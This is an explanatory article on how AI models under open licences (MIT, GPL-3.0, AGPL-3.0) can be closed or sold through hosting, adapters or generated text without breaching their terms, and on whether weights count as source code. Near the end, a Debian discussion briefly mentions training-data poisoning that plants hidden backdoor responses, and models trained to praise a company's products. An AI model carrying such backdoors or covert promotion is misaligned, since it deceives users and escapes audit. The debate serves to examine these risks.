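# How AI models released under open licences can be closed or sold without breaching the terms

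## What is released with a model, and what it means to close it

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Developers publish most such models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and usually attach an ordinary software licence. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the site's 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They found 223 under the Apache-2.0 licence and 63 under the MIT licence. Together with a few rarer, similarly liberal licences, these covered 61.4% of the models.

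Open licences often allow a company to download a model, change it, keep the changed version private and charge for access. Closing a model here means keeping a version of a released model private or supplying it only on proprietary terms. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) also uses "closed" for a model that anyone can inspect but that comes without a licence for free use.

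### The contents of a release

A model release is a set of files, and some releases include many more than others. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), which grades releases by how complete they are, lists 17 components. The weights are the core component. Inference code loads them into a network of the right design (the architecture) and computes answers. The developer produced the weights by running the training code on the training data. Documentation includes a technical report, benchmark results and a model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a model card should describe the model's intended uses, limits, training settings and datasets.

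The framework has three grades. The lowest requires the architecture, the final weights and some documentation. The middle one adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Only the top grade requires the training data, the code used to prepare it, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

Most developers release much less than the full set of materials behind a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights and code of its V4 models under the MIT licence in April 2026. The larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek (2026) only describes the training data, as public material from the internet and datasets from outside providers under signed agreements. The DeepSeek page on Hugging Face lists dozens of weight files of 13.9 gigabytes each, a folder of inference code, and commands for running the model or serving it to others.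 The company also sells access to V4 through an interface that customers' programs send requests to.

Ai2, a non-profit research institute in the United States, releases much more with its models. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes its fully open releases as including training data, code, checkpoints and evaluations. Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 in December 2025 under the Apache-2.0 licence, and the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry links to the base model's training datasets. An outsider could in principle retrace how Ai2 made Olmo, which nobody outside DeepSeek can do for V4, though anyone with enough hardware can use and alter V4.

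### What people do with the weights

The simplest way to use a released model is to run it on one's own machine. A company with its own or rented servers can also host the model, which means letting others use it over a network without giving them a copy.

Changing a model takes much less computation than making it. *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training a large model from scratch takes around 10^25 arithmetic operations, spread over several months and thousands of processors. Fine-tuning trains the finished weights a little further on new data, which changes them. An adapter is a small separate file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour when loaded with it, without altering the original weights. The usual kind, called LoRA, is between 0.1% and 1% of the model's size and can be made on one processor.

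People also quantise models, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on weaker hardware, and they merge the weights of two or more models into one. Hugging Face lets publishers record which base model theirs came from. In these records, 50% of the derived models are fine-tunes, 33% are adapters, 10% are quantised versions and 4% are merges. The figures exclude unpublished models, such as a fine-tune that a company keeps to itself.

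Distillation reuses a model without needing its weights. The distiller puts questions to an existing model, collects the answers and trains a new model on them. The new model may gain much of the old one's ability without containing any of its weights.

### What the licences ask in return

Permissive licences impose few conditions. SPDX's *MIT License* lets anyone use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software, provided that all copies or substantial portions of it include the copyright notice and the permission notice. Apache-2.0 also requires anyone who distributes changed files to mark them as changed. Neither licence requires anyone to publish or share an improved version, so a recipient may improve the software and sell the result under proprietary terms, as long as the required notices are included.

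A copyleft licence requires reciprocity. The best-known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), currently GPL-3.0. Anyone who passes on a GPL program, changed or unchanged, must do so under the same licence and make the source code available, so that the next person has the same freedom to study and alter it. They may charge money for it, as the Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, states in the licence's preamble. AGPL-3.0, a related licence for programs that run on servers, extends the duty to share source to modified versions that people use over a network.

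Richard Stallman, the founder of the GNU free software project, came to copyleft after he supplied his Lisp interpreter, a program that runs code in the Lisp language, to a company called Symbolics. According to the history of copyleft by Wikipedia's WikiProject WikiFundi, Symbolics improved the program and then refused to let him have the improvements. GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that if a programmer simply gives up copyright, a middleman can make a few changes and sell the result as a closed product, and the buyers get none of the freedom the programmer meant them to have. Copyleft works only where there is a copyright, because the programmer must keep it and use it to grant everyone broad permission, "but not permission to add restrictions of their own", as Stallman writes in *Copyleft and the GNU GPL*.

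### A laboratory, a company and three outcomes

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and publishes the weights, the inference code and a model card. A company downloads them and fine-tunes the model on several years of its own customer-support records. The fine-tuned model answers support questions far better than the original. The company runs it on rented servers and sells subscriptions to customers, who send in text and get text back. Nobody outside the company holds the new weights or sees the support records, and the laboratory gets neither money nor improvements.

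A company that closes a model released under an open licence may have breached the licence, done what the licence was meant to permit, or used a gap in it, and each case calls for a different response. If the company failed to meet any condition that the licence attaches to what it did, it is in breach, whether or not anyone has noticed. If it met them all, the closing is permitted in the full sense when the result fits the licence's purpose, as its drafters state it. If the result defeats that purpose, the company has used a gap in the licence. People tend to call all of this theft or normal business without asking which licence the laboratory chose.

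If the laboratory chose the MIT licence, the company's conduct passes both checks, because that licence isn't meant to keep later versions open. Software has had cases like this for decades, and the GNU Project's *Why Copyleft?* criticises one. Nvidia built a proprietary compiler for its graphics chips on LLVM, a compiler toolkit under a non-copyleft licence, and kept the chips' instruction set secret. The GNU Project considers this a serious harm to free software, but it criticises the people who released LLVM on those terms and does not accuse Nvidia of breaking them. A laboratory that dislikes this outcome has no legal claim and should have picked another licence.

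Gaps are harder to illustrate, because the result has to be both lawful and unwelcome. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using PhoBERT, a Vietnamese language model under AGPL-3.0. The paper presents a program that takes a description of what somebody does with a model and checks it against licence terms written as logical rules. For a hypothetical seller who hosts PhoBERT unchanged, the program reported no duty to disclose source, since AGPL-3.0 ties that duty to network users to having modified the licensed program. The loss in this case is small, because anyone can still get the same PhoBERT from its makers.

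The company with the support records has changed the weights, so that escape would not help it. Under plain GPL-3.0 it has a better one, because most of the duties begin only with "conveying", the licence's word for passing on a work so that others can make or receive copies. The company could therefore sell access to its model without releasing the new weights. The GNU Project knows about this gap and offers the AGPL for server programs because the GPL does not deal with them. Still, a laboratory that picks the GPL to keep every version of its model open will not get what it wanted if someone else offers a better version only by subscription.

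The company would breach the licence if it also shipped the model inside a desktop program and left out the MIT notice. Adding one short text file would make this lawful. Nobody may ever find out about the breach, and the laboratory may be partly to blame, since many models are released without the licence text that users are supposed to pass on. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that this text was missing from 95.8% of the permissively labelled models they audited. Where a model did come with a full licence and notice, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept the notice.

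StarCoder, a code-writing model whose licence forbids certain uses, is the clearest single case. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 321 applications that use StarCoder and carry a recognisable licence of their own, and 314 of them had dropped its terms. Probably not all of these are breaches. The researchers found the applications by searching GitHub, a site for sharing code, for programs that load the model by name. A program can do that without containing a copy of the weights, and a developer who passes on no copy may have fewer obligations under the licence, or none. The researchers also compared licence labels, not full legal texts. But it seems very unlikely that all 314 developers had read the licence and concluded that it didn't apply to them.

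### The claim that a GPL model can be closed

Few people would be surprised to see a company close a model released under the MIT licence. But Duan, Zhao and colleagues write in their paper's introduction that a licensee can close somebody's published model, even one under the GPL, "without violating any terms". If they are right, the GPL, which Stallman's project devised to stop people closing software, does not stop them closing models.

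Researchers give two main reasons why a model released under an open licence can be closed or sold without breaching the terms. First, most open-source licence terms start to apply when someone distributes the work, and offering it as a service, which is how most people use a model, usually does not count as distribution. Second, a seller can offer the model's outputs instead of the model. When the researchers described a combination of PhoBERT and a Chinese model under GPL-3.0, sold as a service, their program reported a duty to disclose source. It no longer reported that duty when the seller offered only material that the combined model had generated.

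So the program's results support parts of the claim better than the whole. None of the published settings covers the laboratory's case, in which a company charges for access to a fine-tuned model that it hosts under GPL-3.0 alone. For that case, the claim rests on a reading of the licence. To apply the GPL to models, the researchers deliberately stretched its definition of source code to include weights, so that they would catch every possible problem. They say that courts will decide whether such licences are valid for models, and that their results are not legal advice. They are also promoting a set of model licences that they drafted with a law firm. None of this makes them wrong, but it is a good reason to check each step of their argument.

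Whether the GPL requires the company to share depends on three questions: whether there was distribution, whether there was derivation, and whether the licence binds the company. A "no" to any of them would be enough to free the company from that duty. If the answer to all three is "yes", a fourth question, what counts as source, determines what the company would have to hand over.

1. Did the company distribute the model? Its customers receive answers and never a copy of the weights. If hosting is not distribution, the GPL's main duties never begin. Under AGPL-3.0 the company would have to ask instead what it owes to people who use a modified version over a network.

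2. What is the source code of a model? The GPL defines source as the preferred form for making modifications. If that means the weights, the company could comply by handing over a file of numbers and keeping its support records. If it includes the training data, the company would owe material that the laboratory may never have published for its own model.

3. Is the company's model a derivative of the laboratory's, meaning a work based on it closely enough that the licence reaches it? Fine-tuned weights look like the easy case. An adapter contains none of the laboratory's numbers, a distilled model has only learned from its answers, and a page of generated text is not a model at all.

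4. Does the licence bind the company in the first place? The GPL works by giving permission for things that copyright would otherwise forbid. Legal scholars doubt that copyright covers weights, and if it doesn't, the company may never have needed the laboratory's permission.

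## Hosting a model without distributing it

The company with the support records has never given anyone a copy of its fine-tuned model. Most of the duties in GPL-3.0 would therefore not apply to it, because they begin only when a licensee conveys the work. AGPL-3.0 has almost the same text. *Reading AGPL* (2021), a line-by-line guide to the licence, lists only three differences: a new name, a revised preamble and an added paragraph in section 13, which is the change that matters for a hosted model.

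### Conveying and private use

Under GPL-3.0, to "propagate" a work is to do anything with it that would infringe copyright without permission, except running it on a computer or changing a private copy. To "convey" a work is to propagate it in a way that lets others make or receive copies. Conveying excludes "mere interaction with a user through a computer network", as long as no copy is transferred. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) defines both terms in the same words.

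The older GPL-2.0 uses the word "distribution" instead. *The Gift that Keeps on Giving*, an article on copyleft, notes that United States copyright law never defines that word, and that the drafters of GPL-3.0 chose neutral terms to suit the laws of different countries. What counts as distributing a model is therefore more open to dispute under GPL-2.0.

Section 2 of GPL-3.0 lets people make, run and propagate covered works that they do not convey "without conditions", provided that their licence remains in force. A covered work is the original program or anything based on it, so this freedom extends to modified versions. According to the Free Software Foundation's *The most frequently asked frequently asked questions*, GPL-2.0 left the freedom to modify privately implicit, and GPL-3.0 made it explicit.

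These permissions cover everything the company does. Section 9 lets anyone download and run the model without accepting the licence. Fine-tuning makes a work based on the model, which section 2 allows. Copying the new weights between the company's own machines is propagation but not conveying, because no outsider receives a copy. Selling subscriptions is not conveying either, because customers only interact with the model through a network. The company therefore owes them no source, licence text or notice that somebody else made the original model.

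A careless company could still lose these permissions, because they last only while the licence remains in force. Under section 8, anyone who propagates or modifies a work in a way the licence does not permit loses their rights automatically. A company that shipped a GPL model to some customers without source would also lose its permission to keep fine-tuning that model for its own servers. It would regain its rights provisionally by ending the violation, and permanently if the copyright holder sent no notice within 60 days after that.

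Rented servers are a harder case, because a copy of the weights then sits on another firm's machines. Section 2 of GPL-3.0 lets people convey a work to contractors who modify it exclusively for them or provide facilities for running it. The contractor must act only on the client's behalf and under its direction and control, and the contract must forbid the contractor from copying the client's own material outside that relationship. The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Final Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) explains that large users of free software often hired outside developers or had other firms run their data centres, and that it was unclear whether GPL-2.0 allowed this. The drafters thought the practice basically harmless, but kept the allowance narrow so that nobody could use it to supply customers.

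The client can keep only its own changes confidential and must pass on everyone else's material with the usual GPL freedoms. In a program, one can usually identify the lines each party wrote, but fine-tuning can change numbers throughout the weights file, so the client could not easily separate its share from the laboratory's. This probably matters little in practice, since a server operator who wants the original weights can download them from the laboratory.

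A company conveys its model when it uploads it to a platform that sells access on its own account, because the platform isn't working exclusively for the company. The platform must therefore receive the model under the GPL, with source. Nobody else has to receive it, because the GPL gives rights to people who get a copy, and the platform's customers get only answers. The platform may publish the model, though, and the company cannot forbid it, because section 10 bars further restrictions on recipients.

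### Giving customers a copy

If the company releases an offline phone app containing the fine-tuned weights, every customer who installs it receives a copy, so the company is conveying the model. It must license the whole modified work under the GPL to anyone who comes to possess a copy, state that it modified the work and when, and supply the Corresponding Source. Whether that source includes the training data as well as the weights is a separate dispute. The company may charge for the app but may not charge a royalty for using the rights the GPL grants. A customer could give the fine-tuned model to a competitor.

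Technical locks would not help the company much. The source it supplies must need no special password or key to unpack or read, so it could not supply encrypted weights. By conveying the work, the company also gives up any legal power to stop people from breaking such a lock to exercise their rights. If it sold the model inside a household device, it would generally have to tell buyers how to install a modified version, unless nobody, including the maker, could install a new version on that device.

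Websites and apps can each convey a model or only host it. The GNU Project's FAQ on the GPL treats JavaScript that a website sends to a visitor's browser as a distributed copy, an explanation that Godefroy (2018) added in *www/licenses gpl-faq.html*. By the same reasoning, a site that runs a small model inside the visitor's browser conveys the weights, because it has to send them there. If an app handles simple questions on the phone and passes hard ones to a larger model on a server, the company's obligations to its customers would cover only the model on the phone.

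So the GPL still limits a company that is happy to host. Some customers, such as hospitals that won't let patient records leave the building, insist on running a model themselves, and the company cannot sell to them without giving them the right to pass the model on.

### From web software to the Affero clause

Programmers faced this problem long before anyone sold access to language models. In August 2001, Abraham Ingersoll wrote to an open-source licensing mailing list on behalf of Dajoba, a firm that published web software under the GPL. Another company had modified Dajoba's code, renamed the application and begun to resell access to it, which is almost exactly what the laboratory complains of.

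Cowan (2001) replied in *GPLv2 'web-app loophole'*, noting that he was not a lawyer. He could see a breach if Dajoba's program displayed a copyright notice to users and the other company had removed it. He also wondered whether running a program for the public might be a "public performance", a right that the GPL does not grant, but he knew of no precedent for applying that idea to software. Otherwise, the company had made a derivative work, as the GPL allows, and had not distributed it. Cowan thought that distribution stops somewhere on a range from selling a program on a disc, through renting out the disc, to letting people use the program over the internet. GPL-3.0 later set that point at the transfer of a copy.

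People called this the "ASP loophole", after application service providers, as firms that supplied software online were then known. According to the Open Source Initiative's *GNU Affero GPL version 3 and the “ASP loophole”*, users cannot read, change or share the code behind the service, and the original developer may face a competitor who has improved that code and will not release the improvements.

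The first licence to deal with hosting without distribution came from Affero, which ran an online service for rating and rewarding members of internet communities. Users of its software could download the complete source from any screen. Affero wanted to stop others from removing that feature, so it added section 2(d) to GPL-2.0 (Affero, 2002). The Free Software Foundation (2002) supported the new licence and said it was considering a similar provision for GPL-3.0.

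The final GPL-3.0 did not include a duty to offer source code to network users. The second draft had an optional clause that developers could attach to their code, and Smith (2007), in *GPLv3 and Software as a Service* on the Foundation's website, explained why the drafters dropped it. The clause obliged people to keep particular ways of delivering source that were already in the code. It was unclear what someone would have to do if they reasonably adapted the program to a protocol that cannot deliver files. The drafters preferred a separate licence, which people who disliked the network duty could avoid. *FSF releases GNU Affero GPL addressing SaaS*, a blog post from the time, reports that most developers who commented strongly disagreed with putting the duty into GPL-3.0. The Foundation published AGPL-3.0 in November 2007, with text that lets people combine work under the two licences.

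This history is relevant to the word "stolen" in the title of the paper by Duan and colleagues. The drafters of GPL-3.0 considered requiring people who host modified programs to release their source. They left the requirement out, added a sentence to make the omission plain, and published another licence for developers who wanted the requirement. The GNU Project has also consistently answered that a company running a modified GPL program on its website does not have to release its changes. Until Godefroy revised the project's public answers in 2018, they included a remark that running a program for the public is "hardly" private use, so a duty to release source would be legitimate. No court has tested this reading for models, but it is hard to see what the laboratory could say against it. The claim that a company can close a GPL model without breaching any terms is correct for hosting.

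### Section 13 of the AGPL

The duty in section 13 applies "if you modify the Program". In these licences, modifying a work means copying from it or adapting it in a way that needs copyright permission, other than by making an exact copy. Oddly for a clause about network services, this condition doesn't mention running a server. *Reading AGPL* traces this to the Foundation's principle that anyone should be free to run a program for any purpose. The Foundation did not want to suggest that copyright lets developers control use. Copyright clearly lets them control changes, so the drafters attached the duty to changes.

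The modified version must then "prominently offer" its source, where an earlier draft had "give". A note in *Rationale for the second draft of the GNU Affero GPL version 3* (brett, 2007) explains that the new wording spares people from having to ensure that every user receives a copy. For a web application, the Foundation suggests a "Source" link. A weights file has no screen for a link, so a company that hosts a model would have to make the offer on its website, in its documentation or in the model's replies.

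The offer must reach "all users interacting with it remotely through a computer network". Some commenters worried that this would cover programs that send requests to a mail or web server, as well as people clicking on a page. brett replied that the drafters intended this, because any narrower wording would invite loopholes or go out of date. So the company's users would include customers whose own software sends text to the model without showing anyone a web page.

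The clause applies only "if your version supports such interaction". A hosted model seems to meet this condition, because a customer sends it text and gets back text that it produced, which is interaction in any ordinary sense. The drafters also said that they wanted the broad reading. A company might argue that a file of numbers does not support interaction with anybody, and that the program serving it is separate software the company has not changed, but this argument seems weak.

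Under the AGPL, users must be able to get the Corresponding Source of the modified version from a network server, at no charge and by some customary means of copying. Only users have this right, so a company with forty business customers need not offer the source to anyone else. But *Reading AGPL* points out that section 5 puts any modified source the company conveys under the AGPL. Each of the forty may therefore publish what they download or open a rival service with it. The company may still charge for access to its servers, but it can't rely on being the only seller.

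### Four ways to host an AGPL model

As with PhoBERT, a company that hosts an unmodified copy of the weights it downloaded has no obligation to its users under section 13 of the AGPLv3. Kaufman, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, takes the same view in *Do I need to provide access to source code under the AGPLv3* and thinks many people misunderstand the point. He recommends offering the source anyway.

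Fewer hosts may qualify than this suggests, because many quantise a model to make it cheaper to run, and a quantised file is not an exact copy. If copyright covers the weights, quantising looks like modifying under the licence's definition. A host could argue that quantising is closer to compiling a program, which changes the form but not the content.

However, a company can do a lot without changing the model's weights. It can put hidden instructions before every customer's question, or have its software find relevant support records and add them to the question. A commenter on Kaufman's article gives a close parallel from ordinary software, a document management system under the AGPL. Adding documents to it or changing its settings is just using the program, so the user doesn't have to share either. The company with the support records might get much of the benefit of fine-tuning this way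 without having to release anything.

A company that hosts a fine-tuned copy of a model under the AGPL has modified the model and must offer its users the source of the new version. Its best way to avoid this would be to have someone else modify the model. *Reading AGPL* describes a blogger who can say he modified nothing, because he runs a version of a program that somebody else modified and shared only with him. The program's maintainer could appeal to the preamble, which refers to the operator of a server, but the guide calls this "a long fight uphill" if a judge finds section 13 clear.

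NYKevin (2025), in *Suprised we aren't seeing more of this*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, describes a difficulty for the drafters, because the clause either binds whoever changes the program, before anybody has run it, or leaves loopholes that defeat its purpose. In one scenario, Alice removes the offer of source but never runs the software, and Bob runs it. Another reader of Kaufman's article thinks the loophole cannot exist, because any company could then use a middleman and the clause would never force anyone to share anything. That argument relies on the clause's purpose, and a court might follow its wording instead.

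For a model, the arrangement would be easy to set up. If the company paid a firm to fine-tune the model on its records, a court could well treat the company as having modified the model through its agent. The defence would be much stronger if the company bought a ready-made version from an independent seller. The seller would have to give the company the source, but perhaps nobody would have to give it to the public.

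If the company trains a LoRA adapter on its records and leaves the laboratory's weights unchanged, it can say that it hosts an exact copy of the model and a small, separate file of its own.

Software developers have had the same argument about libraries, which are ready-made components that larger programs use. *What does the AGPL require?* discusses GRHS, a program that uses an AGPL library called Furgit. The Foundation regards linking a program to a library as making a combined work based on that library. The essay concludes that GRHS is a "modified version" of Furgit, and that whoever runs it for others must provide them with the source. An adapter is tied to its model at least as closely, since it was trained to correct that one set of weights and is useless without it. Some serving software also merges the two in memory, so the machine then holds a changed copy of the weights. Keeping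 the files in separate containers (sealed packages in which server software runs) would not help the company, because the GNU Project says containers don't affect whether two pieces of software form one work.

The drafters foresaw something like this. brett explains that anyone who modifies a program must also provide the libraries it needs, since people could otherwise defeat the licence by putting their changes in a library. But that note concerns what a modifier must hand over, and the company denies that it is a modifier. The laboratory seems to have the better argument, provided an adapter counts as a work based on the model. If a court held otherwise, the company could keep the adapter private and sell access to it together with the model.

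**A model behind a proprietary front end.** Most customers reach a hosted model through a website or app, which the company may have written itself. The company could claim that its customers interact only with the front end, and that only the front end interacts with the model. On the drafters' broad reading this argument fails, and it should, because otherwise anyone could avoid the clause by putting a plain web page in front of an AGPL program. Under that reading, a company with a fine-tuned model would have to make the source offer through the front end.

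The company probably would not have to open the front end. Corresponding Source covers other programs that the work is "specifically designed to require", for instance because the two exchange data intimately. A fine-tuned model doesn't require a particular website, since any program that can send it text will work. *Reading AGPL* leaves open how far the definition reaches when a service consists of several programs calling one another over the web. The risk would be greater if the company built the model into its own program, because the argument about GRHS would then apply to the whole program.

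### What the MG Analyzer reported

Duan and colleagues test licences with a program called MG Analyzer. The user states in a few lines of code which models went into a product and under which licences, what the maker did with the models, and how the maker publishes the result. The program turns this into a graph of linked facts and applies a set of rules to the graph. For each thing produced along the way, it works out whether the inputs' licences make it a derivative, assigns it a licence, and checks whether the maker had the rights that each step required. It then prints notices, such as a duty to keep the licence text; warnings, such as a duty to disclose source; and errors, such as selling something that a licence reserves for non-commercial use.

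The researchers encode their own reading of each licence as rules. Each rule specifies the form of the input, the action, the form of the output and the consequences. In their example for GPL-3.0, combining code with other code produces a derivative that must carry a compatible licence. If the maker publishes it, they take on five duties, including disclosing the source. Use alone creates no duties.

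Licences written for software don't mention models, so the researchers stretched the definition of source code to include training text as well as weights, which they call "fuzzy form matching". They also matched the vocabulary of every licence to a common list of actions. For example, "combine" means that the output contains each input whole and unchanged. It corresponds to linking or aggregating in software licences and to a "collection" in Creative Commons licences, which people mostly use for text and images.

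The example workflow combines model A and model B into model C. A seller then either sells access to C as a service or uses C to generate a body of text and sells the text. The researchers set up the workflow in five ways, three of them without a model B. PhoBERT works in Vietnamese and CKIP-Transformers in Chinese. MG-BY-OS and MG-BY-NC are two of the researchers' own licences. MG-BY-OS has an open-source condition, and MG-BY-NC bans commercial use.

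| Models and licences | Reported when selling access | Reported when selling generated text |
|---|---|---|
| PhoBERT (AGPL-3.0) with CKIP-Transformers (GPL-3.0) | Disclose source (twice); keep licence and notices; state changes; licence not made for models | Licence not made for models |
| PhoBERT alone | Licence not made for models | Licence not made for models |
| MPT-Chat (CC-BY-NC-SA-4.0) with Command R+ (CC-BY-NC-4.0) | Right reserved; commercial use prohibited; licence not made for models | Licence not made for models |
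| One model under MG-BY-OS | Disclose source; keep licence and notices | Nothing |
| One model under MG-BY-NC | Right reserved; commercial use prohibited; licence revocable; keep licence and notices | Commercial use prohibited; licence revocable |

The researchers conclude from these runs that GPL, AGPL and Creative Commons licences "can be easily circumvented" and that their own licences are clearer and more flexible. The results don't fully support these conclusions.

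The program's results depend on how its developers encoded each licence. They encoded the GPL on their own reading that it does not apply to services. They did not publish a run on a GPL model alone, and such a run would only have reproduced that reading. The best evidence for the reading is the sentence about network interaction in the licence itself.

The GPL model does appear in the first row, where selling access produced two warnings to disclose source because an AGPL model is also present. Under section 13 of GPL-3.0, reproduced in a mailing-list post called *Web services and free software*, the AGPL's network terms apply to a combination of works under the two licences. The AGPL adds that the source on offer must include the GPL part. The warnings therefore fit the licences if putting two models together counts as combining them into one work. But the GPL also recognises an "aggregate",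 a set of separate works that merely share a disc or a server, and it does not extend to the other works in one. If a seller ran the two models side by side, sending Vietnamese questions to one and Chinese questions to the other, the result would look a lot like an aggregate.

The third row depends on the same choice. MPT-Chat's licence has a share-alike term, which requires adaptations to carry the same licence. Yet the program gave the combined model the Unlicense, which gives up nearly all of an author's rights and is the researchers' default when no rule requires another licence. Presumably this is because "combine" corresponds to a collection in Creative Commons licences and to linking in the GPL. Neither choice is absurd, but another lawyer could have encoded either one differently and got a different table.

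Fuzzy matching has the opposite effect. It may apply the licences more broadly than a court would, and the researchers say the program would report fewer problems without it. This makes the results that report no problem more persuasive than the warnings. If the program finds no duty to disclose even when it takes the licence to cover weights, a narrower reading won't create one.

The researchers' own licences perform better than the others in the table, but only slightly better at preventing a model from being closed. In the second and fourth rows, where a seller hosts one unmodified model, MG-BY-OS produced a warning to disclose source and the AGPL did not. The terms do differ here, but anyone can already download the model. Disclosure would matter most for a fine-tuned model on a server, and the AGPL also requires it there. MG-BY-OS would have the greatest advantage when compared with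 plain GPL-3.0 on a fine-tuned, hosted model.

When the seller offered only generated text, the program dropped the disclosure warning from every run that had one, and the errors about commercial use from the Creative Commons run. The researchers present selling text as a way around the GPL and the AGPL, but it works just as well against MG-BY-OS, for which the program then reported nothing. Among the five runs, only MG-BY-NC still restricted the sale. Whether any of these licences could cover a model's outputs depends on copyright in the text.

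A subscription service also delivers generated text, so a seller can't avoid the AGPL just by calling its product "content". The program treats the two as different because the user describes one as a service and the other as a literary work. The company with the support records lets customers put questions to the model directly, so they are interacting with it whatever the company calls the product. To benefit from the distinction, the company would have to change what it does, for example by having staff run the model overnight on customers' files and return finished reports in the morning. Nobody outside the company would then use the model over a network, so section 13 probably would not apply. This could work for a business that sells translations or product descriptions, but not for one that depends on instant answers.

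The program also depends on an honest and complete description of how a product was made. The researchers list this as its main limitation, because that information is scattered across model cards and often incomplete. The problem is worse for closed models, since a company that keeps its weights private rarely publishes how it made them.

### Whether hosting an unmodified copy hides anything

The researchers count hosting an unmodified AGPL model as a way to circumvent the licence. One reader of Kaufman's article replies that users can get the source wherever the host got it, and that the host has no changes of its own to protect.

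According to the GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL*, the AGPL exists so that the original author can get the improvements that others run on their servers. The licence's preamble likewise refers to the source of "the modified version running there". A host that changes nothing has no improvements to share, so hosting PhoBERT unchanged does not defeat the licence's stated purpose. At least as far as the developer is concerned, "circumvent" is the wrong word for it.

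The reply is weaker from the user's side, because public source code does not help someone who doesn't know what they are using. *Reading AGPL* imagines a visitor to a blog who cannot find out which program, or which version of it, produced the page. A model's customers are worse off than that visitor, since they see only text. A host that has not modified the model need not name it or pass on its licence, and the laboratory may since have taken the original down.

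An old solution to this problem is to build the offer of source into the program. An unmodified copy then makes the offer automatically, and anyone who removes the offer has modified the program and must provide another. This works badly for models. A laboratory can put the offer into its inference code, but a host will often serve the weights with different software. The laboratory could train the model to name its maker when asked, but the host might well prevent this by putting a hidden instruction before the customer's question, without altering the weights.

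The most serious problem with the exemption is probably that violations are hard to prove. Nobody outside the company can easily tell whether a service runs the laboratory's original model, the original with added instructions, or a fine-tuned version that the company ought to offer to its users. Any of the three may answer differently from the copy on the laboratory's own machine, so different answers don't prove fine-tuning. A company that has quietly fine-tuned an AGPL model can deny it, and the laboratory would need something like a leak or a lawsuit to find out.

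Requiring every host to offer the source, as MG-BY-OS appears to, would not remove that temptation, since a dishonest host could offer the original weights and run others. Nor would it give users control over what happens to their data. The GNU Project concedes that the AGPL has the same limit, because users can't learn from one program's source what other software on the server may be reading or changing their data. But an honest host could comply with little effort, perhaps by linking to the laboratory's page, and its customers would at least know which model they were paying for.

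## What counts as the source code of a model

The company with the support records must provide the Corresponding Source if it ships its fine-tuned model in a phone app or hosts it under AGPL-3.0. This may be a minor burden, or it may require the company to release the support records, depending on what counts as the model's source code.

The *GNU General Public License version 3* defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", and object code as any other form. Programmers almost always modify an ordinary program by editing its text, not the machine instructions a compiler produces from it, so the text is clearly the source code and the instructions are object code. Anyone who conveys object code must also supply the source needed to generate, install, run and modify it, including the scripts that control those steps, but not general-purpose tools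 that they used unmodified. Someone who conveys a work already in source form doesn't have to supply anything else, because the work is its own Corresponding Source.

Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, but people who change a model usually start from them, so it is unclear whether weights count as source code. This question is older than GPL-3.0. Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, has included GNU Backgammon, which uses a neural network to play, since 2001. According to the Debian developer Pappacoda (2025), in *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)*, nobody cared where the network's weights came from for more than 20 years, until language models made people reconsider the question.

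### Weights as their own source

Aigars Mahinovs, on the Debian mailing list in 2025, based his argument on how people use models. Someone who wants a language model for a particular company takes one that already handles language well and trains it further on the company's own data. This requires the weights but not the original training data, which matters only to somebody who wants to recreate the model. Mahinovs compared a model to program settings saved as a memory dump. A maintainer may spend years finding good settings, and anyone can load the dump and adjust it, but the maintainer can't ship the experience used to find them.

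If he is right, the company's app already contains most of what the company owes. Customers must be able to extract the weights and reuse them under the GPL, but the company may keep its records and fine-tuning script private. If the app carried a quantised copy, the company would also owe the full-precision weights, since people generally prefer to fine-tune those.

The argument is weaker when the laboratory releases a better base model. The company can fine-tune the new model on the old records and soon have a better support product, but a competitor with only the old fine-tuned weights cannot. So for at least one common kind of change, the company would rather work from the records than from the weights.

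Russ Allbery, a Debian developer who used to maintain the backgammon package, made a more general version of this objection on the Debian mailing list in 2025. He argued that weights are enough for some modifications but not all, and that they don't show how the model was made, for instance how its makers labelled the data. He also worried about tampering, since a person who controls a small part of the training data can plant a hidden response to certain prompts, and a company could train its model to praise its own products. Free software has always allowed advertising on the understanding that everyone else may remove it. With the training data, people could at least look for the cause of such behaviour and, for smaller models, retrain the model without it.

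Mo Zhou, another Debian developer, planned a demonstration for the Debian mailing list (2025). He would use a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, to plant a backdoor in a toy network, then see how people who call weights the preferred form would repair it by editing its matrices. They would probably say they would retrain it a little, but they would first have to know the backdoor was there.

Allbery calls his definition of source "expansive" because he wants people to be able to audit source as well as modify it. The GPL mentions only modification, so not all of this applies to it. A court would care more about which changes people actually make, and most of the derived models on Hugging Face are fine-tunes and adapters built from weights.

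### Weights as object code

Richard Stallman, then president of the Free Software Foundation, took the opposite view in 2016. In the thread *Machine learning and copyleft*, Hartley (2016) described a training program and an inference program, both under the GPL, and a public dataset. Hartley asked how a licence could prevent someone from improving the training program, using it to train a new model and publishing the model without the improved program. Stallman replied that a training program is in effect a compiler, with the dataset as its source code and the model as its object code. He therefore considers it unethical to release a model made from a privately modified dataset, because that is releasing a compiled program without its source.

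His analogy doesn't quite fit Hartley's case, in which the dataset stays the same and only the training program changes. If the model itself is under the GPL, the changed program isn't exempt from Corresponding Source, because the exemption covers only tools used *unmodified*. But Stallman saw no point in relicensing the two programs to force the release of training material. He compared that to an interpreter whose licence lets it run only free programs. Lawyers had told him that such a restriction was not a lawful use of copyright in the United States.

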